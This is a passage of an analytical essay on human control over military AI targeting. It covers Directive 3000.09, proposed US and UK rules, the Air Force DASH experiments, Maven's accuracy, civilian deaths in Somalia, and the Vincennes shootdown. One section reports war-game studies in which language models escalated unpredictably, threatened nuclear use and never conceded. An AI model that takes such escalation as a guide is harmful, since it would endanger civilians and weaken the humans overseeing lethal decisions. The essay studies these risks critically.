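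The states have not agreed on whether the instrument will be binding, which weapons it should prohibit, or how much human control it should require. Two years of drafting could therefore produce a treaty, a set of voluntary principles, or no agreement.

These talks cover lethal autonomous weapons, so they probably exclude decision-support systems. The experts' 2025 draft describes a weapon that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Maven would not fit that description, because a person orders the strike. Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes it, would not fit either. If the final text doesn't specify how much the person must do, a state might avoid the rules by adding an "approve" button to an autonomous weapon. The UN General Assembly is separately discussing military AI in general, including decision support, but that discussion has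 produced no binding rules.

### Empty approvals and unverifiable bans

Critics say that approval may become a formality, especially when software proposes more targets than people can check, and experiments on automation bias support this concern. Supporters can reply that the person should have more time and better information, and that the extra work is often manageable. Reviewing 1,000 targets, roughly the first day's total in the Iran campaign, would take about 83 hours at five minutes each, or seven officers working twelve-hour shifts. If two officers independently spent half an hour on each target, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, or 84 officers. A force able to carry out that many strikes in a day could find those officers, and could complete many of the reviews beforehand.

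More officers would not help much if they all saw the same wrong label, so they would also need access to the original evidence. Extra staff would not solve the problem at the airfield either if twelve objects arrived within two minutes. Requiring approval for every shot there would probably let some missiles through. The Red Cross's proposals avoid this by allowing automatic fire at military objects under tight limits, but this means dropping the requirement that a person approve each attack.

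Verification is the other difficulty. An inspector who counts Patriot launchers cannot tell whether a crew will use automatic or semi-automatic mode in a war. A treaty could require time-stamped records of every approval and let investigators examine them after a suspicious attack. A government could still forge the records or withhold them as military secrets.

Some arms treaties lack routine inspections, and their results have been mixed. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty relies mainly on governments' own reports, yet its members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection body, and secretly built a vast germ-weapons programme.

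A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably be easier to enforce than a rule requiring human approval for every attack. If investigators recovered the software from a captured drone, they might find out whether it could select people as targets and attack them without a link to an operator. They would find it much harder to establish from wreckage whether an officer had approved a particular shot.

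## The case for limits set before the fighting

An officer who approves a shot may be deciding very little. For this reason, the third camp would put most human control into design, testing, target lists, rules of engagement and the choice of weapon.

At the airfield, the people who set the threat values and hit probabilities had already shaped the recommendation, and others had supplied three interceptors instead of ten. If the base had closed the surrounding airspace that afternoon and warned local pilots, a light aircraft would probably not have been there. The warning might have protected a pilot better than anything the officer could do in forty seconds.

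Supporters of setting limits before the fighting can accept that a person should approve an attack when there is time, but they object to treating that approval as the main safeguard.

### Targeting as work that many people share

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how air forces choose targets, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that control over an attack is spread across a whole organisation. NATO's targeting cycle begins with the commander's objectives. Staff then develop targets, match weapons to them, assign forces, carry out the mission and assess the result. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb acts near the end of this process and may never see the target. The pilot relies on the analysts who identified it, the lawyers who reviewed it and the planners who chose a bomb small enough to spare the house next door. Few people would say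 that such an attack lacks human control, even though the pilot knows less about the target than several people at headquarters.

Australia made a similar case at the UN talks in 2019 for what it called a "system of control". Its paper described several layers of control, none of which has to be sufficient alone. They begin with law and design, continue through testing, training, weapon settings and rules of engagement, and end with a review after the weapon is used.

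This describes bombing well, but it assumes that people carry out the earlier stages. Maven now detects, nominates and ranks targets at those stages. An armed force that relies on early control therefore needs rules for its planning software as well as its weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American attempt to write such limits down. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to the use of force in general, so it doesn't require a human decision about each shot, and the directive never defines "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the same is true of the 2023 text.

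The directive contains the idea of a mission envelope. A weapon must complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Emil Michael, who told senators that the directive needs updating, is the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials review the weapon again before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition in Michael's place. They check that it leaves room for human judgement, that tests were realistic, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

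Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing or legal review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only objects as targets.
- Similar weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels on operations.
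- Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, which could include some jammers.

Under the directive, choosing a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, counts as selecting a target, but choosing a model of tank does not. The table applies these definitions to hypothetical new American weapons or software that work like some familiar examples.

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
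|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a lorry its pilot has chosen | No | The pilot selected the target |
| Swarm sent to attack one particular tank column | No | The column is a specific target group |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model | Yes | The software selects the individual tanks |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship |
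| Gun that fires automatically at people approaching a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |
| Maven Smart System | No | The directive covers weapon systems only |

The second row may explain why Stanley calls Swarm Forge "semi-autonomous". If a commander designates a column and the drones divide the tanks among themselves, the operator has still selected the target group. But if the drones can also search for other tanks after the column scatters, the system probably no longer counts as semi-autonomous.

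The airfield's automatic mode would also be exempt from senior review, because it defends a base with people on it. The exemption depends on the intended targets, which are incoming missiles and drones. Under the directive, a mistaken shot at a piloted aircraft would be an "unintended engagement", but the risk of one doesn't by itself require a review.

The directive doesn't cover pure decision-support software at all, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It also excludes cyber capabilities, which would probably include the Army's planned all-agent cyber-defence team. A recommendation program built into a weapon would fall under the directive, but would not necessarily need senior review. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to identify, cue and prioritise targets as long as an operator selects them, and an officer who accepts the software's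 nomination after a glance has formally done so.

### The unfinished update

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it made the process clearer without imposing major new limits. President Trump's memorandum has since ordered another update, which was still pending in July 2026, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since then.

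Tan argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than start again. Governments do define the term differently. China told the UN talks in 2018 that one mark of such weapons is that nobody can stop them once they start, which would exclude Patriot because its crew can halt it. The American definition includes weapons that an operator can override. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand copied that definition almost word for word into a bill she introduced in June 2026.

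Frequent software changes would remain a problem even with a better definition of a weapon. The directive requires a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside its original approval. If a drone received a new target-recognition model every month under the Pentagon's push for rapid updates, somebody would have to decide each time whether the change was large enough to require a new review, and the directive provides no measure for that.

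### The rules before Congress

Congress could put firmer limits into law. In June 2026 a Senate panel approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the panel kept the phrase about appropriate human judgement but tried to say what it requires. Systems would need:

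- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do it;
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that restores manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The panel would also write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, create a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. At the same time, it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

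The panel also wanted commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The phrase identifies who is responsible for an attack, but a commander could be responsible without having understood the attack. The requirement to record how the software chose its targets is more useful, because an investigator can check whether the record exists.

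The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach in an early draft of its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which gave the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The draft extended those policies to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, and named target development and engagement recommendations as examples. That would cover Maven and probably Agent Network, closing the largest gap in the current directive. But the draft left the Pentagon to decide how much human involvement each kind of system needs. The Arms Control Association describes the version that the full committee approved in June as sparer than the Senate's.

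Negotiators then combined the two chambers' bills, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on 8 December without mentioning which autonomy rules they had kept. The agreed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy in unmanned surface vessels and on standards for autonomous weapons used against small drones, but these deal with particular equipment. The Senate panel's general rules are therefore best treated as a proposal.

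### How Britain's rules differ

Britain's rules apply to military AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers AI projects across the Ministry of Defence, from planning to retirement. Large parts of the ministry each have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones upwards. A British equivalent of Maven would fall under these rules even though it does not fire weapons.

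The British standard for human involvement is no more precise than the American one. A 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The British standard therefore covers more of the process Ekelhof describes, but officials still have to decide what involvement is appropriate in each context. JSP 936 is also an internal policy, which the ministry can rewrite without a vote in Parliament.

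### Turning limits into software

A written limit restrains a program only if something checks it. Engineers can put a small gate between the agents and the launcher, much like the guard programs in the CoAX experiment. For the airfield it could work like this:

1. The orchestrator asks to launch interceptor 2 at an object.
2. The gate reads the object's position, speed and path directly from the radar, so that an agent's shortened summary cannot mislead it.
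3. It compares these readings with the limits that the officer has approved.
4. It permits the launch, blocks it or refers it to the officer, and records which rule applied.

The gate can be ordinary code without a language model, so the same readings always produce the same answer. The officer might give it three rules:

- **Mission envelope:** until 06:00, the system may fire without asking at objects on a ballistic path that are within 20 kilometres and heading for the airfield.
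- **Permission before each launch:** the system must repeat the civilian radio query and may not fire if the object answers.
- **Return to a person:** the system must ask the officer about any object outside the envelope, and about any launch that would use the last interceptor. If the officer doesn't reply, it must not fire.

If the fast object is on a ballistic path and doesn't answer the query, the system fires two interceptors at it. The slow object is outside the envelope, so the system refers it to the officer, who has most of the forty seconds left and nothing else to decide. The best argument for setting limits in advance is that software can handle the cases that hardly need a person, which leaves the officer more time for the others.

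The last rule also involves a moral choice. If the slow object is an armed drone and the officer is too busy to answer, the drone gets through. That afternoon, somebody judged this better than shooting down a light aircraft by default.

Suppose radar interference creates a false ballistic track, as it did in Iraq in 2003, while a friendly jet is returning to the airfield. The false track is inside the envelope, and the civilian query gets no reply because no aircraft is there. Two interceptors would remain after the launch, so the gate launches without asking the officer. The interceptor finds no missile and hits the jet, although the gate has applied all three rules correctly.

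A fourth rule could forbid automatic fire within ten kilometres of a friendly aircraft. It would save the jet but would also switch off automatic fire whenever friendly aircraft were landing, which may be when the enemy most wants to hit the runway.

Rules that return a decision to a person need a working communications link. A drone whose link is jammed can't refer a decision to anyone, so its only safe fallback is to stop, but some armed forces want autonomy precisely so that drones can keep operating when jammed. A commander can still limit beforehand where and for how long a drone may continue. Whether engineers can show by testing that it will stay within those limits is a separate problem.

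### Broad limits, changing facts and wartime pressure

Critics say that limits of this kind are too broad to control anything. "Appropriate" human judgement could mean deciding on each target or approving a plan the week before. Supporters answer that the general rule must be flexible because it has to cover both a ship's last-ditch gun and a drone that searches for hours. That is reasonable if officials then write exact limits for each weapon and mission, since the general rule alone restricts almost nothing.

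Exact limits can greatly reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose a drone may attack military lorries on a road that carries 30 civilian vehicles an hour, and its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one. In two hours, 60 civilian vehicles pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that the drone attacks at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. In ten minutes, five vehicles pass, and the chance is about 5%. The commander can't predict which vehicle the software will misidentify, but can limit how many pass during the mission by making it shorter. The drone will also find fewer enemy lorries in a shorter mission, so commanders will often be tempted to extend it.

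The objection that facts change after people set the limits is harder to answer. The duty to call off an unlawful attack still applies once the limits are in place. In the farmyard strike, a rule could send the decision back to the officer if anyone comes within 200 metres of the lorry, but it would work only if a sensor detected the family and the software recognised them as people. The rule could not alert the officer that the lorry no longer mattered because its unit had surrendered. Limits that expire quickly help because they force somebody to look again, but renewing them every few minutes becomes much the same as approving each attack.

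Armed forces may also loosen their limits under pressure. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review for urgent military need, which can arise often in a war. Swarm Forge's request for drones that adjust their own confidence thresholds would let software loosen a limit in flight. Engineers can make limits harder to loosen by allowing any operator to tighten them but requiring two people to relax them.

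Supporters can add that approvals weaken in war too. An officer who starts spending five seconds on each target instead of five minutes may leave little trace, whereas widening a written limit can leave a record of who did it and when. This is an advantage only if somebody outside the chain of command reads the record. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Congress has begun to take an interest, and LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on autonomous-weapon waivers among the notable parts of the previous year's defence act. The Senate panel's rules would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work as expected against an adaptive enemy, but in the same year the Pentagon asked to cut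 that office's budget by two-thirds.

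## Whether machine recommendations are faster and better than staff work

The amount of oversight that machine recommendations need depends partly on how good they are. If software often makes worse choices than the staff it replaces, the case for having a person decide each attack is stronger, and anyone who relies instead on limits set in advance has to set tighter ones.

Software clearly produces recommendations faster than staff do. The evidence that its recommendations are also better is much weaker. Most tests measure whether a crew could carry out a plan, and few measure whether the target was the right one or how many civilians would have died.

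### Scarlet Dragon

The best-known figure for Maven's speed comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of what the software adds. The figure appears to come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report on how the corps adopted Maven.

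The comparison is between the number of people each cell needed for a similar output. One cell was fighting a war, while the other was in an exercise two decades later, with faster networks and better imagery that would have helped it even without AI. The count of 20 presumably leaves out the engineers who maintain the software. The comparison, as CSIS quotes it, also does not cover how often each cell chose a wrong target.

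Much of the gain may come from gathering data faster rather than from better judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that his people used to spend about 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analysing it. All three camps could welcome software that eliminated the gathering time, which would make such a team about 33 times as fast without improving its decisions.

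CSIS also calls the 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It cites an anonymous official who told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS describes no test behind either claim.

### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The experiments, held in Las Vegas, usually last two weeks. Software companies and a team of military programmers watch crews of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in battle, and then write tools to help them. The crews try the tools in simulated combat.

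In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of these tasks together in a larger experiment, called MASH.

| Experiment | Task | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Deciding which actions against something on the battlefield are possible, permitted and desirable | Average decision time fell to a seventh with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions, with error rates similar to people's |
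| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choosing a weapon for a target | About 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for people | Accuracy similar to people's |
| DASH 3, late 2025 | Building a whole plan, including fuel, timing, routes and supporting aircraft | Under a minute for software, about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best software's plans workable, against 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six jobs in the time one used to take, by one officer's account | Not published |
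| DASH, July 2026 | Battle management with changing rules of engagement | Not published | Not published |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the clearest account of a test method. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then worked through similar but not identical scenarios with new software that five teams had written during the event. Because the runs with the new software came second, practice could explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one.

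Seven teams took part in the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, software produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a lower ratio, with ten options from the software and three from the crew. The two figures may describe different tools or different ways of counting.

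The difference matters because somebody has to check the options. At a minute each, checking ten options takes ten minutes, so the crew still finishes sooner than the 16 minutes it needed alone. But 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, which would take five hours to check. A tool that produces hundreds of options therefore also has to rank them, and the officer can check only the first few and must rely on the ranking for the rest.

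The general said that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said, the software proposed an infrared-guided weapon although cloud would have blocked its sensor. He reasonably blamed this partly on the short development time. The Department of War also reports that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Without that change, a crew would have received about three invalid recommendations in ten.

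**How the Air Force judged quality.** DASH 3 produced the most impressive result, 97% against 48%. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the 97% came from the best software in the experiment, while the 48% describes people's performance in general. Seven teams supplied software, so an average across all seven would be a fairer comparison with the human figure. An armed force can choose to buy just the best tool, but the top score in one test is often partly due to luck and tends to fall when the tool is tested again.

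The Air Force has not explained how it reached these percentages. Its announcements don't state the number of plans, the criteria for calling one workable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Trained crews also produced workable plans less than half the time, which is odd. The standard may have been very strict, or the scenario may have required the crews to plan for space and cyber operations outside their normal work.

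Weather remained a weak point. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the tests, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that it was important to include weather in DASH 3. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include it, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. A plan that accounts for a closed airfield may still send an infrared weapon into cloud. The organisers said they saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. One American lieutenant described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point.

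Errors can also build up when one tool's output feeds the next, as in MASH. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only 73% of the time. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes the participants as expert evaluators who gave immediate feedback to developers sitting behind them. This arrangement is good for improving software but unlikely to produce an impartial score. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysts were still working on the data and that initial trends showed much faster decisions.

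According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the July 2026 experiment measured crews in real time, with and without the companies' tools. The measurements could answer some of these doubts if the Air Force published them.

These experiments establish that software drafts plans much faster than people do. A drop from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is far too large for practice or generous scoring to explain. But a plan counts as workable if a force could carry it out, which is a modest standard. In DASH 2, the crews started from a target that somebody had already identified. At the airfield, sending an interceptor at the slow object would count as workable even if a family were aboard.

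### Smaller tests of tactical planning

Academic work on tactical planning is at an earlier stage. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) found that software could generate and simulate options for a ground battle fast enough to help commanders during the fighting, at least in some scenarios. It left open how best to evaluate the simulated results and present them to a commander. Corbett's *AGAMOTTO* (2026) describes a similar tool for the US Army. Early experiments with the tool found benefits and practical constraints.

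Tests with experts can be very small. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) asked three Brazilian fighter pilots to rate three language models' answers to five questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The models drew on one chapter of a 1985 manual about two aircraft fighting one. On a question about why pilots fly in pairs, two models averaged 4.67 and the third averaged 4.00. That gap is only two points in total across the three raters, so one pilot scoring differently could have changed the order. The questions also tested knowledge of the manual, which is useful in an assistant but very different from choosing a manoeuvre in combat.

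### How well Maven recognises objects

Maven's software often makes the first identification, but the published figures for its accuracy are old. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* as reporting that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. No accuracy figure appears to be public for the models that US forces used against Iran. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2017, so the old figures probably understate the accuracy of today's software. But CSIS cites no accuracy data for its claim that Maven can speed up decisions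 "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

A single percentage would be hard to interpret, because software can miss a real target or mark something harmless as one. Suppose a drone films 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones. Software that finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 5% of the civilian ones will mark 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones. Nearly three-quarters of the marked vehicles will be civilian, even though both percentages look good. The false-alarm rate matters most for civilians, and the published Maven figures omit it.

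Software can also recognise an object correctly without establishing that it is a lawful target. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

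If Barakat's account is right, Maven worked as designed and detected a real vehicle that the people watching had not noticed. The fatal judgement was that the men inside were a threat, and better vehicle detection would not have corrected it. Maven's success may even have made the outcome worse, because the vehicle could not have been attacked if it had gone unnoticed.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

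Shabibi's article, which The Intercept published with the monitoring group Airwars on 18 November 2026, is a rare attempt to compare harm to civilians before and after an armed force adopted AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version on Airwars' site, reports that Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Airwars collects local reports of each alleged US strike in Somalia, and the article compares Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival.

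| Airwars' counts for Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52. If the earlier rate had continued, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians instead of 79. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had so few strikes that, by a standard statistical test, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

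Commanders choose how many strikes to carry out, as supporters of Maven could point out, but one of the programme's purposes is to find more targets faster. A fair assessment therefore needs both the number of strikes and the civilian deaths per strike. If software halved the civilian deaths per strike but led commanders to carry out four times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would double.

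**Other explanations.** The rules for strikes in Somalia changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the article names all these factors.

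The timing suggests that the new rules explain much of the increase, since the pace of strikes rose sharply after the rules changed but very little once Maven was available. The Mail & Guardian reported 14 strikes in 2016. Amnesty International counted 34 in 2017 after Trump's decision, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, and 47 in 2018. That is about 3.8 strikes a month in the nine months after the rules changed and 3.9 a month in the following year, when Maven was available.

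Amnesty's counts are lower than Airwars' and cover only the first of the two years after Maven's arrival, so they don't rule out a later effect. But they show a problem with the comparison, because the two years "before Maven" include about eight months under the looser rules. Separating those months would test the software better but leave even fewer strikes to compare.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the article concedes that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. It claims only that there is no evidence the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that claim but do not establish that Maven caused the extra deaths.

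A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars occur. Their article includes no response from the Pentagon. When Amnesty made similar allegations about strikes in Somalia in 2019, US Africa Command replied that al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, had an interest in making false claims about civilian deaths.

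Local reports of civilian casualties call for caution, but official counts have problems too. The Airwars page *US Forces in Somalia* lists five civilian deaths that the US military has confirmed, compared with 91 to 167 that Airwars considers credible or confirmed. Airwars generally requires at least two credible sources for a report it grades as "fair". The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that the US command had tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019, although the command acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

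The study will be harder to repeat with current software. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the command has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 but stopped publishing estimates of casualties and civilian harm last year.

### Language models in war games

Newer agents use language models to interpret orders and propose actions, so their judgement matters as well as their ability to identify objects. Most published studies test that judgement in games about international crises.

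*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional nations, which chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulations began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers ran each combination of model and starting situation ten times and scored every action for severity. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

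That study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national-security experts and to language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. When the researchers told a model to simulate teams of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths, its choices hardly changed. A staff officer who asks a model for a cautious second opinion might therefore not get one.

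The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1 recommended notably more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The choice of supplier may affect the advice a commander gets, even if the order and the facts are the same.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They chose actions from a scale where 450 marked the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. All three readily threatened nuclear attack and were often willing to use tactical weapons, but they rarely reached the top of the scale, and Claude never went above 850.

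GPT-5.2 twice reached 1,000, the maximum, without choosing it. The game included accidents that could make an action more severe than the player intended. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen 950, a final nuclear warning, and in the other 725, an expanded nuclear campaign. Both choices were short of all-out war, but close enough that an accident raised them to 1,000.

None of the models made even a symbolic concession when losing. The study suggests that training may have taught them to escalate but not to give way, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design could also have contributed, and because no humans played, it is unclear how unusual this was.

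These crisis-game studies are weak evidence about the decision facing the officer at the airfield. The models acted as heads of state with a huge range of options, whereas a tactical agent usually chooses among a few assets under rules of engagement. The games also gave the models a written account of what had happened, so they barely tested the officer's main difficulty, which is that nobody knows what the slow object is.

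Two findings may still apply to tactical decisions. Models can make different choices from the same starting point, which would be a serious fault in software that assigns interceptors. An agent that rarely concedes might also be slow to recommend holding fire, breaking off a pursuit or letting a doubtful target go. An engineer could test for this reluctance with a hundred tactical cases in which the right decision is not to shoot. Researchers have so far focused more on strategic decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for instance, covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

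### A comparison that would settle the question

An armed force could find out much more without inventing any new technology. A useful test would have these features:

- **The same cases.** Staff without the software, the software by itself, and staff using the software would all work on identical cases. Some should come from past operations whose facts investigators later established, and in a good number the right answer should be not to attack.
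- **Blind scoring.** Experts from outside the programme would judge the plans in a common format, without knowing who or what produced them. The organisers would fix the criteria beforehand and publish results for every tool, including the worst.
- **Real conditions.** The cases would include cloud, jamming, late reports, decoys and orders that change halfway through. The clock would run until a person had finished checking the recommendation.
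- **Harm as well as speed.** Judges would count wrong targets, expected civilian deaths and losses to the force's own side. They would report the most serious errors separately, because an average can hide one plan that bombs a hospital.

The test would need about 430 plans each from the software and the staff to have a good chance of detecting a difference if the software's plans were sound 95% of the time and the staff's 90%. Judging that many plans would be a lot of work for experts, but the total is far smaller than the 6,000 solutions a single company generated in an hour during DASH 2.

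Simulated cases leave out some of what happens in war, so a force could also run the software during operations and record its recommendations without showing them to staff. Analysts could later compare these with the staff's decisions wherever the facts became clear, but often the facts stay unclear. For example, if the software marks a lorry and the staff let it pass, nobody may ever learn who was driving.

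For software already in use, the Pentagon could give each major update to some commands a few months before others, and record for every strike whether software had nominated the target. Investigators could then compare civilian harm under the old and new versions during the same months. If a president loosened the rules for all commands at once, as Trump did for Somalia in 2017, the change would affect both groups, so it would be much less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the software.

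## Whether a human check catches the machine's mistakes

Even software that outperforms a military staff will sometimes nominate the wrong target, and anyone who wants a person to approve each attack is counting on that person to notice the mistake. Crews have supervised automated air defences for decades, so there is some evidence of how well this works. The crew of an American warship shot down an airliner in 1988 after misreading correct data, and in 2003 Patriot crews shot down friendly jets because they trusted false data.

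### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

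The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing the whole time, yet several crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The aircraft was at almost 13,000 feet when the first missile left the ship, but one operator remembered 7,800 and told investigators they had been unable to forget that figure.

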